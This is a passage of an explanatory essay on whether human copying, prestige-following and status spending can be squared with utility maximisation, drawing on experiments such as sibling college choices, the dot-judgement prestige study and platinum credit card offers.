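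These students had already seen the direct method when they copied the useless actions, and using the first box taught them nothing new about whether those actions mattered, so much of their copying was probably an attempt to do what the experiment seemed to require. The zoo visitors were under no such pressure, but they had never seen the direct method. Both results make sense if people copy a stranger's whole method when it is the only one they know, and otherwise copy mainly when they think someone expects it.

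Over-imitation therefore shows that people don't always choose the easiest method they can see, but a broader utility function could still explain the copying. Charging people for each useless step, say a pound, would be a stronger test. A maximiser who copied to avoid having to think should then stop. Someone who kept paying with nobody watching would be much harder to describe as a maximiser. These experiments also provide little evidence about the role of status, because the demonstrator at the zoo was an ordinary stranger.

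### Plans as copied behaviour

The copying description can also apply to behaviour that looks like planning. In its strongest version, people have no general ability to work out long-term plans. They have only separate habits, such as saving for a deposit or ordering a cake a week before a birthday, learned from others and triggered by particular situations. A school leaver may compare colleges because everyone in her year does, rather than to pursue a career. Or she may do it because nothing else has occurred to her, or because it suits the kind of person she wants to be.

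If people copy their plans, one explanation for why the plans so often work is that people whose habits happened to serve some goal became successful and gained status, so others copied them. After enough generations, most of the habits available to copy are useful, even if the people who have them never worked out why. The technology company founder is a modern example. Successful founders gain high status, and people who take on the role learn to describe themselves as pursuing a goal and pick up useful habits, such as working hard and asking for advice.

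Supporters of this view can also argue that people are unlikely to learn long-term planning by being rewarded for it. The pleasure of eating a cake comes a week after ordering it, so it is hard to see how the brain could credit the order for the pleasure. But people can also learn by being told things. Someone who hears from her mother that a bakery needs a week's notice, and uses that fact to get a cake on the right day, is still planning.

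The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes a more moderate case in *Decision-making, Cultural Transmission and Adaptation in Economic Anthropology*. He imagines a group of foragers who all copy whoever has the most children. They adopt that person's arrows, food and tracking techniques without comparing them with alternatives. If some of these helped the person to raise children, they spread, and after several generations the group is well adapted to its environment, although nobody has weighed advantages against disadvantages. Henrich offers this rule as an illustration and does not claim that people follow it.

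Most of Henrich's real examples are farmers. In one Honduran town, farmers plant maize together with sorghum, which an anthropologist explained as a compromise between a preference for maize and the need for a crop that survives drought. To calculate the right mixture, a farmer would have to remember many harvests and estimate how much each crop's yield varies. Even then, she would know nothing about the yields of rice or millet, which nobody there routinely plants. When Henrich asked a Mapuche farmer in Chile why his neighbours planted only winter wheat, the farmer answered, "It's our custom." In one part of Peru, colonists and indigenous farmers clear forest at very different rates, although Henrich thinks their circumstances differ much less. He suspects that what they learned growing up explains more of the gap than present costs and benefits.

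Henrich accepts that people sometimes weigh costs and benefits, but his argument shows that sensible behaviour is poor evidence of individual calculation. This is compatible with describing people as utility maximisers, since that description never required anyone to calculate. A farmer who copies the best local practice may act just like one who maximises her harvest. The two would behave differently if conditions suddenly changed. If the price of wheat collapsed, a maximiser would consider other crops at once, whereas a copier would wait until someone worth copying had switched.

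### Following a brother or sister to college

Copying is hard to detect in everyday life because similar people make similar choices even without copying. Siblings share parents and often a school, so attending the same college is weak evidence that one copied the other. *O Brother, Where Start Thou?* (Altmejd, Barrios-Fernández and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by using admission cutoffs in Chile, Croatia, Sweden and the United States. An applicant who scores just above a cutoff is much like one who scores just below it, but only the first gets in. If the younger siblings of these two groups later make different choices, the older sibling's admission is almost certainly the cause.

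In Chile, for example, older siblings just above the cutoff were nearly 50 percentage points more likely to enrol at the college than those just below it, and their younger siblings were 1.8 points more likely to enrol there. Dividing the second number by the first gives 3.8 points, the effect of an older sibling's enrolment on a younger sibling's chance of enrolling. The table shows the equivalent figures for all four countries, based on more than 400,000 pairs of siblings. The baseline is the percentage of younger siblings who would have applied or enrolled anyway.

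| | Applied: baseline | Applied: increase | Enrolled: baseline | Enrolled: increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 44.7% | 7.6 points | 13.2% | 3.8 points |
| Croatia | 52.3% | 10.9 points | 25.3% | 8.4 points |
| Sweden | 20.6% | 13.2 points | 3.2% | 4.9 points |
| United States | 10% | 27.9 points | 1% | 17.2 points |

The American estimates are imprecise, and the true effect on enrolment could plausibly be from 7 to 28 percentage points. But the effect appears in four very different systems. In the United States, an older sibling's enrolment also made the younger one 23 points more likely to attend any four-year college. This increase was concentrated among students whose backgrounds made college less likely.

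If an older sister studied economics at one university, her younger brother became more likely to go to that university and slightly more likely to study economics there. He did not become noticeably more likely to study economics in general, so younger siblings did not seem to be copying their older siblings' careers.

Younger siblings also followed older ones to colleges that looked like poor choices. Altmejd and colleagues compared the programme that each older sibling narrowly got into or missed with the one they would otherwise have attended. In the quarter of Chilean cases where the first programme compared worst on pay, its graduates earned on average about $10,000 a year less than those of the alternative. Even there, an older sibling's enrolment raised the younger one's chance of applying to the college by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 9.0 in the quarter where the programme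 compared best. This looks like copying without regard to consequences, although the lower-paid programmes may have had advantages that earnings do not measure, since the older siblings had ranked them higher.

### Whether information explains it

A utility maximiser might follow a sibling to save money, to have company, or because the sibling's place makes her admission easier. Altmejd and colleagues find little support for these explanations. The effect appears in Sweden, where college is free, and persists when siblings are at least five years apart and unlikely to study at the same time. Colleges in Chile, Croatia and Sweden admit students on academic performance alone, so having a sibling there doesn't help. Younger siblings' school grades also didn't improve, as they might have if an older sibling's success had made them more ambitious.

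Information is a better explanation. The Chilean system offers more than 1,400 combinations of college and subject, too many for anyone to investigate. An applicant can learn things from a sister's stories about her lecturers and social life that a brochure leaves out. A sensible person may prefer an option she knows well to one that looks slightly better on paper.

If younger siblings learn from the older one's experience, a bad experience should put them off. Altmejd and colleagues report that the effect disappears when the older sibling drops out in the first year, but their estimates support this for Chile and are less clear elsewhere. In Sweden, the effect on applying to the same college fell from 18 points to about 7. In the United States it barely changed, although the effect on attending any four-year college vanished. Dropping out also isn't random, so siblings of dropouts may differ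 from other siblings in ways the data don't capture.

Altmejd and colleagues note that most large-scale campaigns that send students information have little effect on enrolment, whereas one mentoring programme raised women's college enrolment by 15 percentage points. This suggests that information alone is not enough. Older siblings may matter because students find them more relevant and trustworthy than a leaflet, or because they make college seem like something people in their family do. Altmejd and colleagues could not tell whether siblings had this influence by providing better information or by changing preferences. A maximiser would respond to better information. Changed preferences are closer to the copying description, though a sibling's example could also change someone's preferences once, after which they stay stable.

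The effect is also too small to show that people copy most of their plans. In Chile, about 17 per cent of younger siblings enrolled at their older sibling's college when the older one was there. Many of the others may have been copying friends or teachers, which this method can't detect.

### Learning what to want

A person may copy someone's way of reaching a goal or copy the goal itself. In *Cultural Incentive Learning*, Rigoli and Lennon (2025) separate these by describing a decision-maker who knows what each action leads to (opening the fridge leads to chocolate) and how much each outcome is worth (say, 10 for the chocolate and 0 for an empty kitchen). Learning a recipe from a friend changes what the person knows about actions, while coming to want what the friend wants changes the value they place on outcomes.

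People can learn new values without copying anyone. In one experiment, rats repeatedly saw a signal just before they got sugar water. The experimenters then made the rats associate the sugar water with sickness, so that they no longer wanted it. The rats still pressed a lever to see the signal, which they apparently now wanted for its own sake.

To illustrate copied values, Rigoli and Lennon describe an experiment in which children aged three to five received a plastic disc for each correct answer. The discs did not improve the children's performance until they had watched other children receive them. Rigoli and Lennon interpret this as children adopting a goal that they attributed to their peers. But the children may instead have inferred that the discs were useful, perhaps for exchanging later. The rat experiment ruled out this kind of explanation by making the food worthless. A similar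 test with children would let them discover that the discs could not be exchanged for anything, then check whether they still worked to earn them.

A person who copies her goals from others can still maximise utility, because the theory describes how she pursues her values, wherever they come from. A medieval serf who learned to value obedience, for example, could have pursued it consistently. But if a person's goals change whenever her companions do, her choices will not fit a single utility function for long. We could make the function depend on her companions. That would be informative only if it let us predict what she will want in new company.

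### Copying as a way of learning to plan

Copying and planning may also work together. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, simulated learners that searched for rewards in a grid of 100 squares with walls. For the first ten rounds, some learners could watch an expert that already knew the grid. Some of these learners tended to move towards the expert, while others raised their estimate of the value of any move they saw the expert make. None of them tried to work out what the expert wanted or believed.

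Half of the learner types could also plan. They built a map of where each move led and used it to rehearse moves they had not just made. The others learned only from the rewards they received. While the expert was present, every type that watched it did better than those that learned alone.

After the expert left, the performance of learners that had followed it without making a map collapsed, falling below that of similar learners that had never had an expert. Those that had followed it and made a map kept improving and ended up with the best results. They had learned about the useful parts of the grid because the expert had led them there. Their maps also resembled the expert's more closely than did those of planners that had learned alone. When the experimenters swapped two of the rewards, every learner with a map recovered.

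These simulations suggest how people could gain much of the knowledge they need for planning just by copying. They don't support the stronger claim that planning is a set of copied habits, because Keßler and colleagues built the ability to plan into some of the learners. The learners that only followed the expert's moves are the closest match to that claim, and they failed as soon as they were on their own. Nobody has tested the model's predictions on people.

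### Plans that nobody has demonstrated

People often face situations that nobody has shown them how to handle, and many cope. Someone whose town has just flooded may have no example to follow, but she can still work out what to save first and where to take it. At the zoo, most of the people who got the note out without seeing a demonstration used the direct route. That counts against copying as a complete account of behaviour. A supporter of the strongest version of that account could still accept the result, because the puzzle was physical and took only moments, while the dispute is mainly about plans that take weeks or years.

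The behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle raises a related objection in *Hanging On To The Edges* (2017). He accepts that people often keep to social norms even when nobody would notice a violation. But they also abandon or change norms that don't suit them, usually in ways that favour their interests. If people simply absorbed the norms around them, it would be hard to explain why they resist only some. Nettle concludes that they must have some preferences that do not come from their society.

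A defender of copying could reply that people learn how to rebel from other rebels and that a new plan is a combination of old habits, and both are sometimes true. But if any new plan counts as a combination of copied habits, no behaviour could contradict the theory, which is the same problem that the twitching robot example raised for utility. People may also copy general methods, such as working backwards from a goal. Someone who can apply such a method to an unfamiliar problem can plan, even if she learned the method by copying.

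To test the strongest version more directly, researchers could invent a game that lasts several weeks, let participants watch a successful player, and then change the rules so that a very different strategy, which nobody has demonstrated, earns more. Participants who can plan should switch once they understand the new rules, while those who rely on copied habits should keep to the old strategy until they see someone else succeed with a new one. The game would need to be unfamiliar, because otherwise participants could borrow a strategy from elsewhere.

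A different experiment could show why younger siblings follow older ones to the same college. Researchers could give randomly chosen applicants long conversations with students at several colleges, including the older sibling's. If older siblings matter mainly as a source of information, these applicants should be much less likely than others to follow them. If they were just as likely to, that would make it more likely that the older sibling had changed what the younger one wanted.

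## Whom people copy: an experiment on prestige with 800 participants

Following someone of high status can be sensible, because such people often know more than others. According to the leading theory of prestige, people use status as a guide to skill, which makes it hard to tell whether they are following the status or the skill.

### Paying for access to skill

In *The evolution of prestige*, Henrich and Gil-White (2001) argue that natural selection favoured people who copied the most successful members of their group. To copy a good hunter well, a learner has to spend time near him, so learners give him praise, help and respect in return for access. This freely given deference is prestige, as opposed to dominance, which people win by threatening others.

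Deference also helps learners who cannot judge skill for themselves. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, give the example of hunting large, widely scattered animals, where luck strongly affects how much meat anyone brings home. A newcomer would have to watch many hunts to learn who is best, but she can quickly see which hunter the others admire. She still won't know whether his success comes from his bow, his tracking or how well he sleeps. Henrich and Gil-White therefore expect her to copy him broadly, sometimes including things that don't help, such as a charm.

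Being copied can also raise a person's prestige. Nakata, Masumi and Toya (2024), in *Formalising prestige bias*, distinguish signs of prestige that belong to the person, such as a job title, from signs in how others treat that person. A title doesn't change when more people copy its holder, but each new follower makes a popular person look more worth following. A small early lead in followers could therefore grow into a large one that has little to do with skill.

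### Judging dots

In *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly people respond to prestige. They recruited 800 people online and put them in 80 groups of ten. On each of 50 trials, participants saw 80 blue and yellow dots for one second and judged which colour was more common. The majority colour always had 42 dots, and people were right about 65 per cent of the time. On the last 40 trials, participants made their own judgement and then had to choose a group member to copy.

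Participants chose whom to copy from a table that showed how many times others had copied each member so far and how accurate that member had recently been. The accuracy figure covered the last 1, 3, 5 or 10 trials, depending on the group, and counted only judgements that people made before copying. The table gave no names, and its rows changed order on every trial. Morgan and colleagues paid a bonus for each correct judgement, whether participants made it themselves or copied it.

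They then used 20,035 of these choices to estimate a formula that gives each member a weight:

weight of member i = 1/D + β_P × Pᵢˢ/ΣPˢ + β_A × Aᵢʳ/ΣAʳ

D is the number of people in the group, P is how often others have copied a member, and A is the member's recent accuracy. The sums run over the whole group. The chance that a participant chooses a member is that member's weight divided by the total of all the weights. (The full version also allows some participants to choose more randomly than others.)

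The exponent s is the prestige sensitivity. If s is 1, a member copied twice as often as another gets twice as much weight from prestige. Morgan and colleagues estimated s at 2.76, which gives that member nearly seven times as much weight (2^2.76). They estimated the sensitivity to accuracy, r, at 22.35, so a member with eight of the last ten judgements right got about 20 times as much weight from accuracy as one with seven.

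The two β values measure how much prestige and accuracy mattered overall, and they varied with how many past trials participants could see. The last column of the table gives the average Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when others copy every member equally often and approaches 1 when they all copy the same person.

| Past trials shown | Weight on prestige (β_P) | Weight on accuracy (β_A) | Ratio of prestige to accuracy | Gini coefficient |
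|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.6 | 7.4 | 3.35 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 12.1 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 14.7 | 35.6 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 12.3 | 30.9 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Suppose that in a group of ten, others have copied Ana 20 times, Ben 10 times and nobody else. If participants see only the last trial, in which Ana was wrong while Ben and four others were right, the formula predicts that they choose Ana 65 per cent of the time. If they see the last ten trials, in which Ana got seven right, Ben eight and everyone else six, they choose Ben about 70 per cent of the time.

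The Gini coefficient for copying averaged 0.47 across all the groups, which is the value for a group where two people receive two thirds of the copying and the other eight share the rest equally. Random choices would have produced a value below 0.1. But influence was just as unequal when participants relied mainly on accuracy, because most of them followed the most accurate member. Unequal influence alone is therefore not evidence that people are following status.

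According to the university's press release, *From leadership to influencers* (ASU News), popularity sometimes attracted participants more than objective accuracy did. This happened only in the groups that saw a single past trial, which is a poor measure of accuracy. When participants had better evidence of skill, they gave it more weight than popularity.

In the groups that saw one trial, popularity was also a poor guide to skill. Participants one standard deviation more accurate than their group's average were copied only about 8 per cent more, a difference that could be due to chance. In the groups that saw ten trials, such participants were copied about 50 per cent more. People therefore relied most on prestige where it was least informative. This was understandable, because they had little other information and could not easily tell how the popular members had become popular.

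### What natural selection would favour

Morgan and colleagues also simulated the evolution of sensitivity to prestige. In the simulation, 2,000 individuals of varying ability spent 40 trials in groups of 20, choosing whom to follow. Those who followed more able individuals tended to have more offspring. Offspring inherited their parents' sensitivity to prestige, sensitivity to accuracy, and relative weighting of the two, with small mutations.

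After 5,000 generations, the sensitivity to prestige was around 3 and the sensitivity to accuracy around 20, close to the values for real participants. The simulation selected only for following able people, apart from a tiny penalty for high sensitivity. This suggests that even someone who wants only good information should respond strongly to prestige.

The simulation matched participants less closely in how they weighed prestige against accuracy. Simulated individuals evolved to give prestige more weight in every condition, whereas real participants did so only when they saw a single trial. Morgan and colleagues suggest that irrelevant factors can distort prestige outside the laboratory, which was impossible in the simulation. By the simulation's standard, participants in three of the four conditions relied on prestige too little, but this standard is rough because the simulated individuals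 differed widely in ability and the real participants may have been more alike.

### Copying by choice

Morgan and colleagues made everyone copy, so their experiment does not show how often people would copy if they had a choice. Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) gave participants that choice in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*. Groups of up to ten took a 100-question quiz, and each member could either answer a question or use another member's answer. During the first 40 questions, those who copied saw the other members' scores in some groups and only random ID numbers in others. During the last 60, they could choose what kind of information to see.

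When earlier copying had been based on scores, participants preferred to see how often each member had been copied rather than members' ID numbers. When they could choose to see the scores instead, they mostly did. We would expect both choices from people who use prestige as a substitute for evidence of skill.

In the groups where earlier copying had followed ID numbers, the counts were meaningless. Brand and colleagues report no strong evidence that participants preferred them. Their estimate implies that participants chose the counts about 83 per cent of the time, but the plausible range is 45 to 97 per cent. Even a strong preference would not have put participants at a disadvantage, because the only alternative was a random number.

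Prestige could also mislead people by carrying over to unrelated skills, as when an athlete gives medical advice. Henrich and Gil-White wrote that prestige can be specific to one domain, but also that prestigious people have influence outside their own. *Trusting the experts* (Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan, 2021) tested this with 397 participants and a quiz on art, geography, languages and weights. Participants strongly preferred to see how often others had copied a person on the current topic. Their next choice was the total for all topics, then the count for a different topic, and last a random ID number. When the only alternative to ID numbers was the count for a different topic, they copied on 7 per cent of questions, compared with 14 to 20 per cent in the other conditions.

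Some carry-over between topics is sensible, because people who did well on one topic tended to do well on others. First-round scores correlated with second-round scores at 0.47 to 0.71 within a topic and 0.29 to 0.55 between topics. People's total first-round scores predicted their second-round geography scores better than their first-round geography scores did (0.59 against 0.47). Participants may therefore have paid too little attention to general prestige, at least in geography.

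### Reputations outside the quiz

The participants in these experiments are strangers, and their prestige lasts one session. Jiménez and Mesoudi reviewed research on longer-lasting reputations and found mixed evidence that they reflect skill. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, men with a reputation as good hunters were better archers, could draw stronger bows and knew more about animal calls, but did not have sharper eyesight. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, men named as important for their personal qualities knew no more about medicinal plants than other men. Most of these nominations went to men with formal positions, so they may have measured power more than prestige.

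People do not always copy those with real status either. Brand and colleagues describe an earlier study of volunteer groups in Cornwall, such as chess and rowing clubs. Members could nominate one person to complete a bonus round of a quiz for the group, and they chose the person with the best quiz score rather than the most respected one.

The evidence from children is also weaker than it first appeared. In McGuigan's experiment, five-year-olds copied useless steps more from high-status adults, but Jiménez and Mesoudi point out that the children copied only the head teacher significantly more than the low-status adults. The head teacher was also familiar to the children and had authority over them. In a later experiment, children saw bystanders watch one stranger closely and ignore another, and the children copied useless steps equally from both strangers.

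Chimpanzees also copy selectively. Horner, Proctor and colleagues (2010), in *Prestige Affects Cultural Learning in Chimpanzees*, trained two females in each of two groups to put plastic tokens into different containers for the same reward. In each group, one female was older and high-ranking and had introduced new behaviour to the group before, while the other was younger, low-ranking and inexperienced. The other chimpanzees mostly used the older female's container.

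Fear of the older female probably doesn't explain this, since the others had watched both models from about the same distance. But the experiment cannot separate the effects of rank, age and past success, and it included only two pairs of models. Both containers also gave equally good rewards, so a chimpanzee that cared only about food could have made the same choice.

### How a maximiser can end up in a crowd

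A person who cares only about being right will sometimes copy others against her own evidence. Suppose people take turns guessing whether an urn contains mostly red or mostly blue balls, knowing that two thirds are the majority colour. Each person privately draws a ball, puts it back and announces a guess. The first two people draw red and guess red. The third draws blue, but she can infer from the earlier guesses that the first two drew red. Two red draws outweigh her blue one, so the odds are 2 to 1 that the urn is mostly red, and she should guess red too.

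The fourth person learns nothing from her guess, because she would have guessed red whatever she had drawn. He is in the same position as she was, so he should also guess red, and so should everyone after him. Economists call this an information cascade. If people follow their own draw whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, one cascade in five settles on the wrong colour, because two wrong draws in a row are a quarter as likely as two right ones. Copying is still better than ignoring the others, which would make a person wrong a third of the time.

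Morgan and colleagues paid participants for accuracy, so following popular members may have been the participants' best response to poor information. A crowd that follows an unskilled leader could therefore consist entirely of utility maximisers.

### People copy too little

In experiments with games like the urn one, people follow others less often than a maximiser would. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data on almost 30,000 decisions from 13 experiments. The average participant went against her own draw only when the odds that it was misleading were above 2 to 1, although anything above even odds would have justified it. The third person in the urn example faces odds of exactly 2 to 1.

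Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found a smaller bias in largely the same data. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the private draws from each experiment's results, although participants knew the true figure. If the draws were misleading unusually often, people who had sensibly trusted them would seem to have made a mistake. Using the true figures lowered the threshold to odds of about 1.6 to 1. When following others was the better choice, participants did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent in Weizsäcker's analysis, and they earned 87 per cent of what the best choices would have earned. In another experiment by the same group, with almost 20,000 observations, the bias nearly disappeared.

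People are similarly reluctant to copy in other tasks. In *Social information use and social information waste*, Morin, Jacquet and colleagues reviewed five types of experiment and found 45 studies in which people made too little use of what others knew, and only four in which they made too much. In one common type, participants estimate a quantity, see someone else's estimate and then revise their own. *Developmental differences in social information use under uncertainty* reports that participants moved an average of 37 per cent of the way towards the other estimate. They should have moved halfway if both people were equally reliable. In the first quiz by Brand and colleagues, 68 of the 225 people who finished never copied anyone, even though participants who copied more scored higher when they had useful information about whom to copy.

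Morin and colleagues conclude that no single explanation accounts for this reluctance. One possibility is that people see information from others as riskier. Cruz y Celis Peniche (2026) tested this in *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information* with 240 British adults, who learned about two crops either by growing them or by watching other farmers' results. They then chose repeatedly between the crop they thought better and a guaranteed payment. Those who had learned from others were no more cautious than those who had grown the crops themselves. The economist Robin Hanson suggests in *The Wisdom Of Others* that people may rely on their own judgement to appear confident, though in an anonymous experiment they could only be doing so out of a habit formed elsewhere.

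These findings count against the strongest version of the copying description, since people who mostly copied others would not stick to their own judgement when it costs them money. They are also a problem for the utility description, because a maximiser who wants to be right would not ignore free and useful information. Cruz y Celis Peniche notes that outside the laboratory people seem to copy too much, for instance when they buy underwear because athletes advertise it. Perhaps people give too little weight to ordinary people's opinions and too much to famous people's.

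### What would count as a failure to maximise

Copying prestigious people would be a failure to maximise accuracy if people kept doing it to their own detriment when they knew that prestige was uninformative. The dot experiment does not show this. Even ten trials are a noisy measure of skill, since someone who is right 65 per cent of the time will usually score between five and eight. The number of times others have copied that person also reflects earlier trials that the table no longer shows, so a maximiser would still give prestige some weight.

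An experiment by Atkisson and colleagues, which Jiménez and Mesoudi describe, comes closer. Participants designed virtual arrowheads and could copy other people's designs. They saw how long others had supposedly spent looking at each design, and in the last of three rounds they also saw the designs' scores. The viewing times were fictional and uncorrelated with the scores, yet participants relied on both about equally. But they had only the viewing times to guide them in the first two rounds, and may not have realised that the times were useless.

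Reputation also matters in programming contests, where participants can build on each other's entries. *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* reports that past leaders had more influence than other contestants, even when their entries did not take the lead and after controlling for each entry's performance. Still, a strong programmer's losing entry may contain ideas worth developing, so building on it could be sensible.

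Hanson argues more broadly on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that people rely on prestige when choosing doctors and lawyers, although betting markets and contracts that pay for results would serve them better. His post includes no measurements of how much people lose by this, and someone looking for a doctor can rarely find such alternatives.

A better test would use a lottery to assign the counts of how often each member had been copied, tell participants so, and show them each member's accuracy over several hundred trials. People who only wanted correct answers would then ignore the counts. If participants lost money by following the most popular member anyway, someone who thinks people maximise utility could reply that they value following popular people for its own sake. Experimenters could check this by gradually lowering the popular member's accuracy until participants switched to someone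 else. If the amount of money participants gave up was stable, and predicted how much they would give up to follow popular people in a different task, they could still be maximising something other than accuracy.

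## Buying for status: credit cards and a friend's investment

In the dot experiment, the only benefit of copying a popular member was a better chance of a correct answer. With purchases, there can be a second motive. When a friend buys a car, a person may learn that the car is good, but she may also want one simply because he has one. Records of who bought what can't separate the two motives, because both lead to the same purchase. Two sets of field experiments could separate them. One let people hear about a friend who wanted something but didn't get it, and the other removed the visible sign of status from a product.

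### A friend who wanted the asset, and a friend who got it

For *Understanding Mechanisms Underlying Peer Effects* (2014), Bursztyn, Ederer and colleagues worked with a Brazilian brokerage that recorded client referrals and so knew which clients were friends or relatives. Its brokers telephoned 150 such pairs and offered each person a new one-year investment. The minimum was 2,000 reais, more than $1,000 at the time and about half of the median client's monthly income. The brokerage had a limited supply, so anyone who asked for the investment entered a lottery with a 50% chance of getting it.

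The broker called one member of each pair first and the other later the same day. In 78 pairs, the first person wanted the asset. Bursztyn and colleagues randomly varied what the second person heard about this.

| What the second person heard | People | Wanted the asset |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the friend | 26 | 42% |
| The friend wanted it but lost the lottery | 24 | 71% |
| The friend wanted it and got it | 28 | 93% |

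The friend had made the same choice in all three groups, so the rise from 42 to 71 per cent is the effect of learning about that choice, and the rise from 71 to 93 per cent is the further effect of the friend owning the asset. The groups were small, and each difference is only just statistically significant.

The first rise looks like a response to information. Hearing of the friend's choice raised demand by 58 percentage points among people who rated their financial knowledge as low, but had no effect among those who rated it as high. The effect also seemed larger when the friend was knowledgeable. These comparisons rest on groups of about a dozen people, but they fit the idea that people use a friend's choice as evidence better than the idea that they copy friends regardless.

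The second rise is harder to interpret. Months later, the brokerage surveyed the people who had chosen the asset after hearing that their friend got it. Sixty per cent said that earning the same return as the friend had been a significant factor, and 80 per cent had thought about what the friend could do with the money. But 44 per cent said it had mattered that they could talk to the friend about the investment, which is a desire for companionship rather than status. The brokerage asked about these motives directly, so the answers probably exaggerate them.

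Perhaps the friend's success in the lottery also made the asset seem better. People whose friend got it were more likely to say their opinion of it had improved (74 against 57 per cent), although the difference could be due to chance. Among the few whose opinion had not improved, 71 per cent still wanted the asset if the friend owned it, compared with 56 per cent if he didn't. Some people may also have felt guilty about buying what a friend had just failed to get.

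### The same benefits, with and without the platinum card

Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues (2017), in *Status Goods*, tested the wish for status more directly. They worked with an Indonesian bank whose platinum credit card normally required an income of about $35,500 a year, which only a tenth of its card customers had. The bank telephoned 835 gold-card holders and offered each of them all the platinum benefits for an extra $26 a year. It offered some customers these benefits on a platinum card and others on a new gold card that looked just like their old one. Callers told both groups that the bank had picked them at random, so that the offer itself would not flatter anyone.

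Of the customers offered the gold card with platinum benefits, 13.7 per cent accepted, compared with 21.0 per cent of those offered the platinum card. When callers offered a third group the platinum card "as one of our top customers", 23.0 per cent accepted, which is not significantly more than 21.0 per cent. By comparison, Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that a 25 per cent discount would have raised demand for the benefits alone by only 3.7 percentage points. They estimate that the card's status was worth roughly $15.50 a year to the average customer, though this depends on several assumptions.

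However, the sales scripts also differed. Callers praised the platinum card's elegant design and predicted that everybody would notice it, while customers in the gold group heard nothing similar. Part of the difference between the groups may come from the livelier pitch or from a liking for the platinum card's dark purple colour.

A second experiment largely avoids the problem of design. The bank told 93 platinum customers that it was considering a diamond card, identical to the platinum one except for its appearance and a slightly higher fee. Of the 51 who heard only this, 21.6 per cent wanted it. The other 42 also heard that the bank had lowered the income requirement for the platinum card, so many people with lower incomes than theirs would now get one. Among them, 40.5 per cent wanted the diamond card. The sample is small, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 7 per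 cent of the time. But if the difference is real, it is good evidence of a status motive, because the diamond card was the same in both groups and only the platinum card's exclusivity had changed.

Records of 2,492 other customers suggest that people use the platinum card more where others can see it. Restaurants, bars and similar places accounted for about 18 per cent of transactions among the platinum customers with the lowest credit limit, compared with 11 per cent among the gold customers with the highest. The share of online purchases, which nobody sees, was about the same. In a survey, platinum customers did not report eating out significantly more often, and 48 per cent of them had another card that offered cash back, so these customers were apparently giving up money to pay with the platinum card in company. The cards were not assigned at random, so people who cared more about status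 may have been more likely to get a platinum card, but they would still be using it to show their status.

### Whether self-esteem reduces the demand

People might also buy status goods to feel better about themselves. Bursztyn and colleagues first tested this with 167 of the bank's customers, but the sample was too small to give a clear answer. They then recruited 405 people online. Half wrote about something that had made them proud, and the rest summarised a film. Everyone then chose between a $500 gift card for Old Navy, an ordinary clothing brand, and Armani gift cards of various values.

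When the Armani card was worth $400, 15 per cent of the film group chose it, compared with 7 per cent of the group who had written about a proud moment. When it was worth $500, the figures were 30 and 22 per cent. The pride group chose Armani less often at all five values, and the combined effect is statistically significant. But writing about a proud moment raised measured self-esteem by only 0.17 standard deviations, and in the film group people with higher self-esteem were no less keen on Armani. The result is suggestive but needs a larger replication before anyone relies on it.

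### Putting rank into the utility function

An economist can accept all these findings and still describe the customers as maximisers, by adding rank to what they want. Suppose a woman's utility is

U = ln c + ¼ ln v + v/(v + w)

Here v is what she spends on a visible good, such as a car, c is what she spends on everything else, and w is what her neighbour spends on his car. The last term represents rank, which we can think of as the chance that an acquaintance who compares the two cars ranks hers higher.

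Suppose she has 100 to spend. If she has no neighbour, w is 0 and the last term is 1 whatever she buys, so her utility is highest when she spends 20 on the car. If a neighbour with the same income and utility function moves in, a better car also improves her rank. Their choices settle when each spends about 33 on a car.

| Spending on cars | Her utility | His utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both spend 20 | 5.63 | 5.63 |
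| She spends 33, he spends 20 | 5.70 | 5.51 |
| Both spend 33 | 5.58 | 5.58 |

If he spends 20, she gains by spending 33. He then gains by matching her, which puts them level again. Neither can gain by cutting back alone, yet both are about as badly off as if they had kept spending 20 and lost 4 per cent of their income. Each has maximised a stable utility function throughout, so wasteful spending on status is not evidence that people fail to maximise utility.

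It is difficult to tell how much of such a person's spending is for status. Vostroknutov (2007), in *Preferences over Consumption and Status*, shows that if we only observe someone among the same people, we can shift value between the consumption and status terms without changing any predicted choice. A car worth 8 for comfort and 4 for status leads to the same decisions as one worth 2 for comfort and 10 for status.

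Vostroknutov's solution is to observe the person in different company. A student may go three days without sleep to join a fraternity, but would not do so at home over Christmas. This behaviour still has two possible explanations. He may dislike going without sleep but want the fraternity's respect, or he may enjoy it but sleep at home because he wants the respect of relatives who think better of well-rested people. Vostroknutov proves that, under certain conditions, we can tell which explanation is right by observing the person in overlapping groups, for instance if the student's brother also belongs to the fraternity. The Indonesian bank used the simpler method of keeping the benefits fixed and changing what other people could see.

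### Deriving the concern for rank

The economist Andrew Postlewaite worries that this reply is too easy. *Social Norms and Preferences* (2010) points out that if theorists may add any social term to a utility function, they could explain why the Amish avoid electricity just by giving them a taste for avoiding it. Such a model has the same problem as the twitching robot's utility function.

Postlewaite proposes keeping the utility function narrow and explaining people's concern for rank by what it gets them. He would rather stay at home, but he goes to work because his employer pays him. Similarly, people with no interest in rank itself may compete for it because it brings things that money can't directly buy, such as a seat on a museum's board or a desirable spouse.

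He illustrates this with a model that he developed with Harold Cole and George Mailath. Parents care only about their own consumption and their son's welfare, and richer sons marry richer women. In a simplified form, parents choose the bequest k that maximises

u(own consumption) + b[u(son's consumption) + F(k)]

where b is the weight they give to their son's welfare and F(k) is the share of families that leave no more than k. F(k) is therefore the son's rank, which determines how rich a wife he finds. Rank appears in what the parents maximise even though they want it only for the marriage. They save more than they otherwise would, and since other parents do the same, their sons end up in much the same order.

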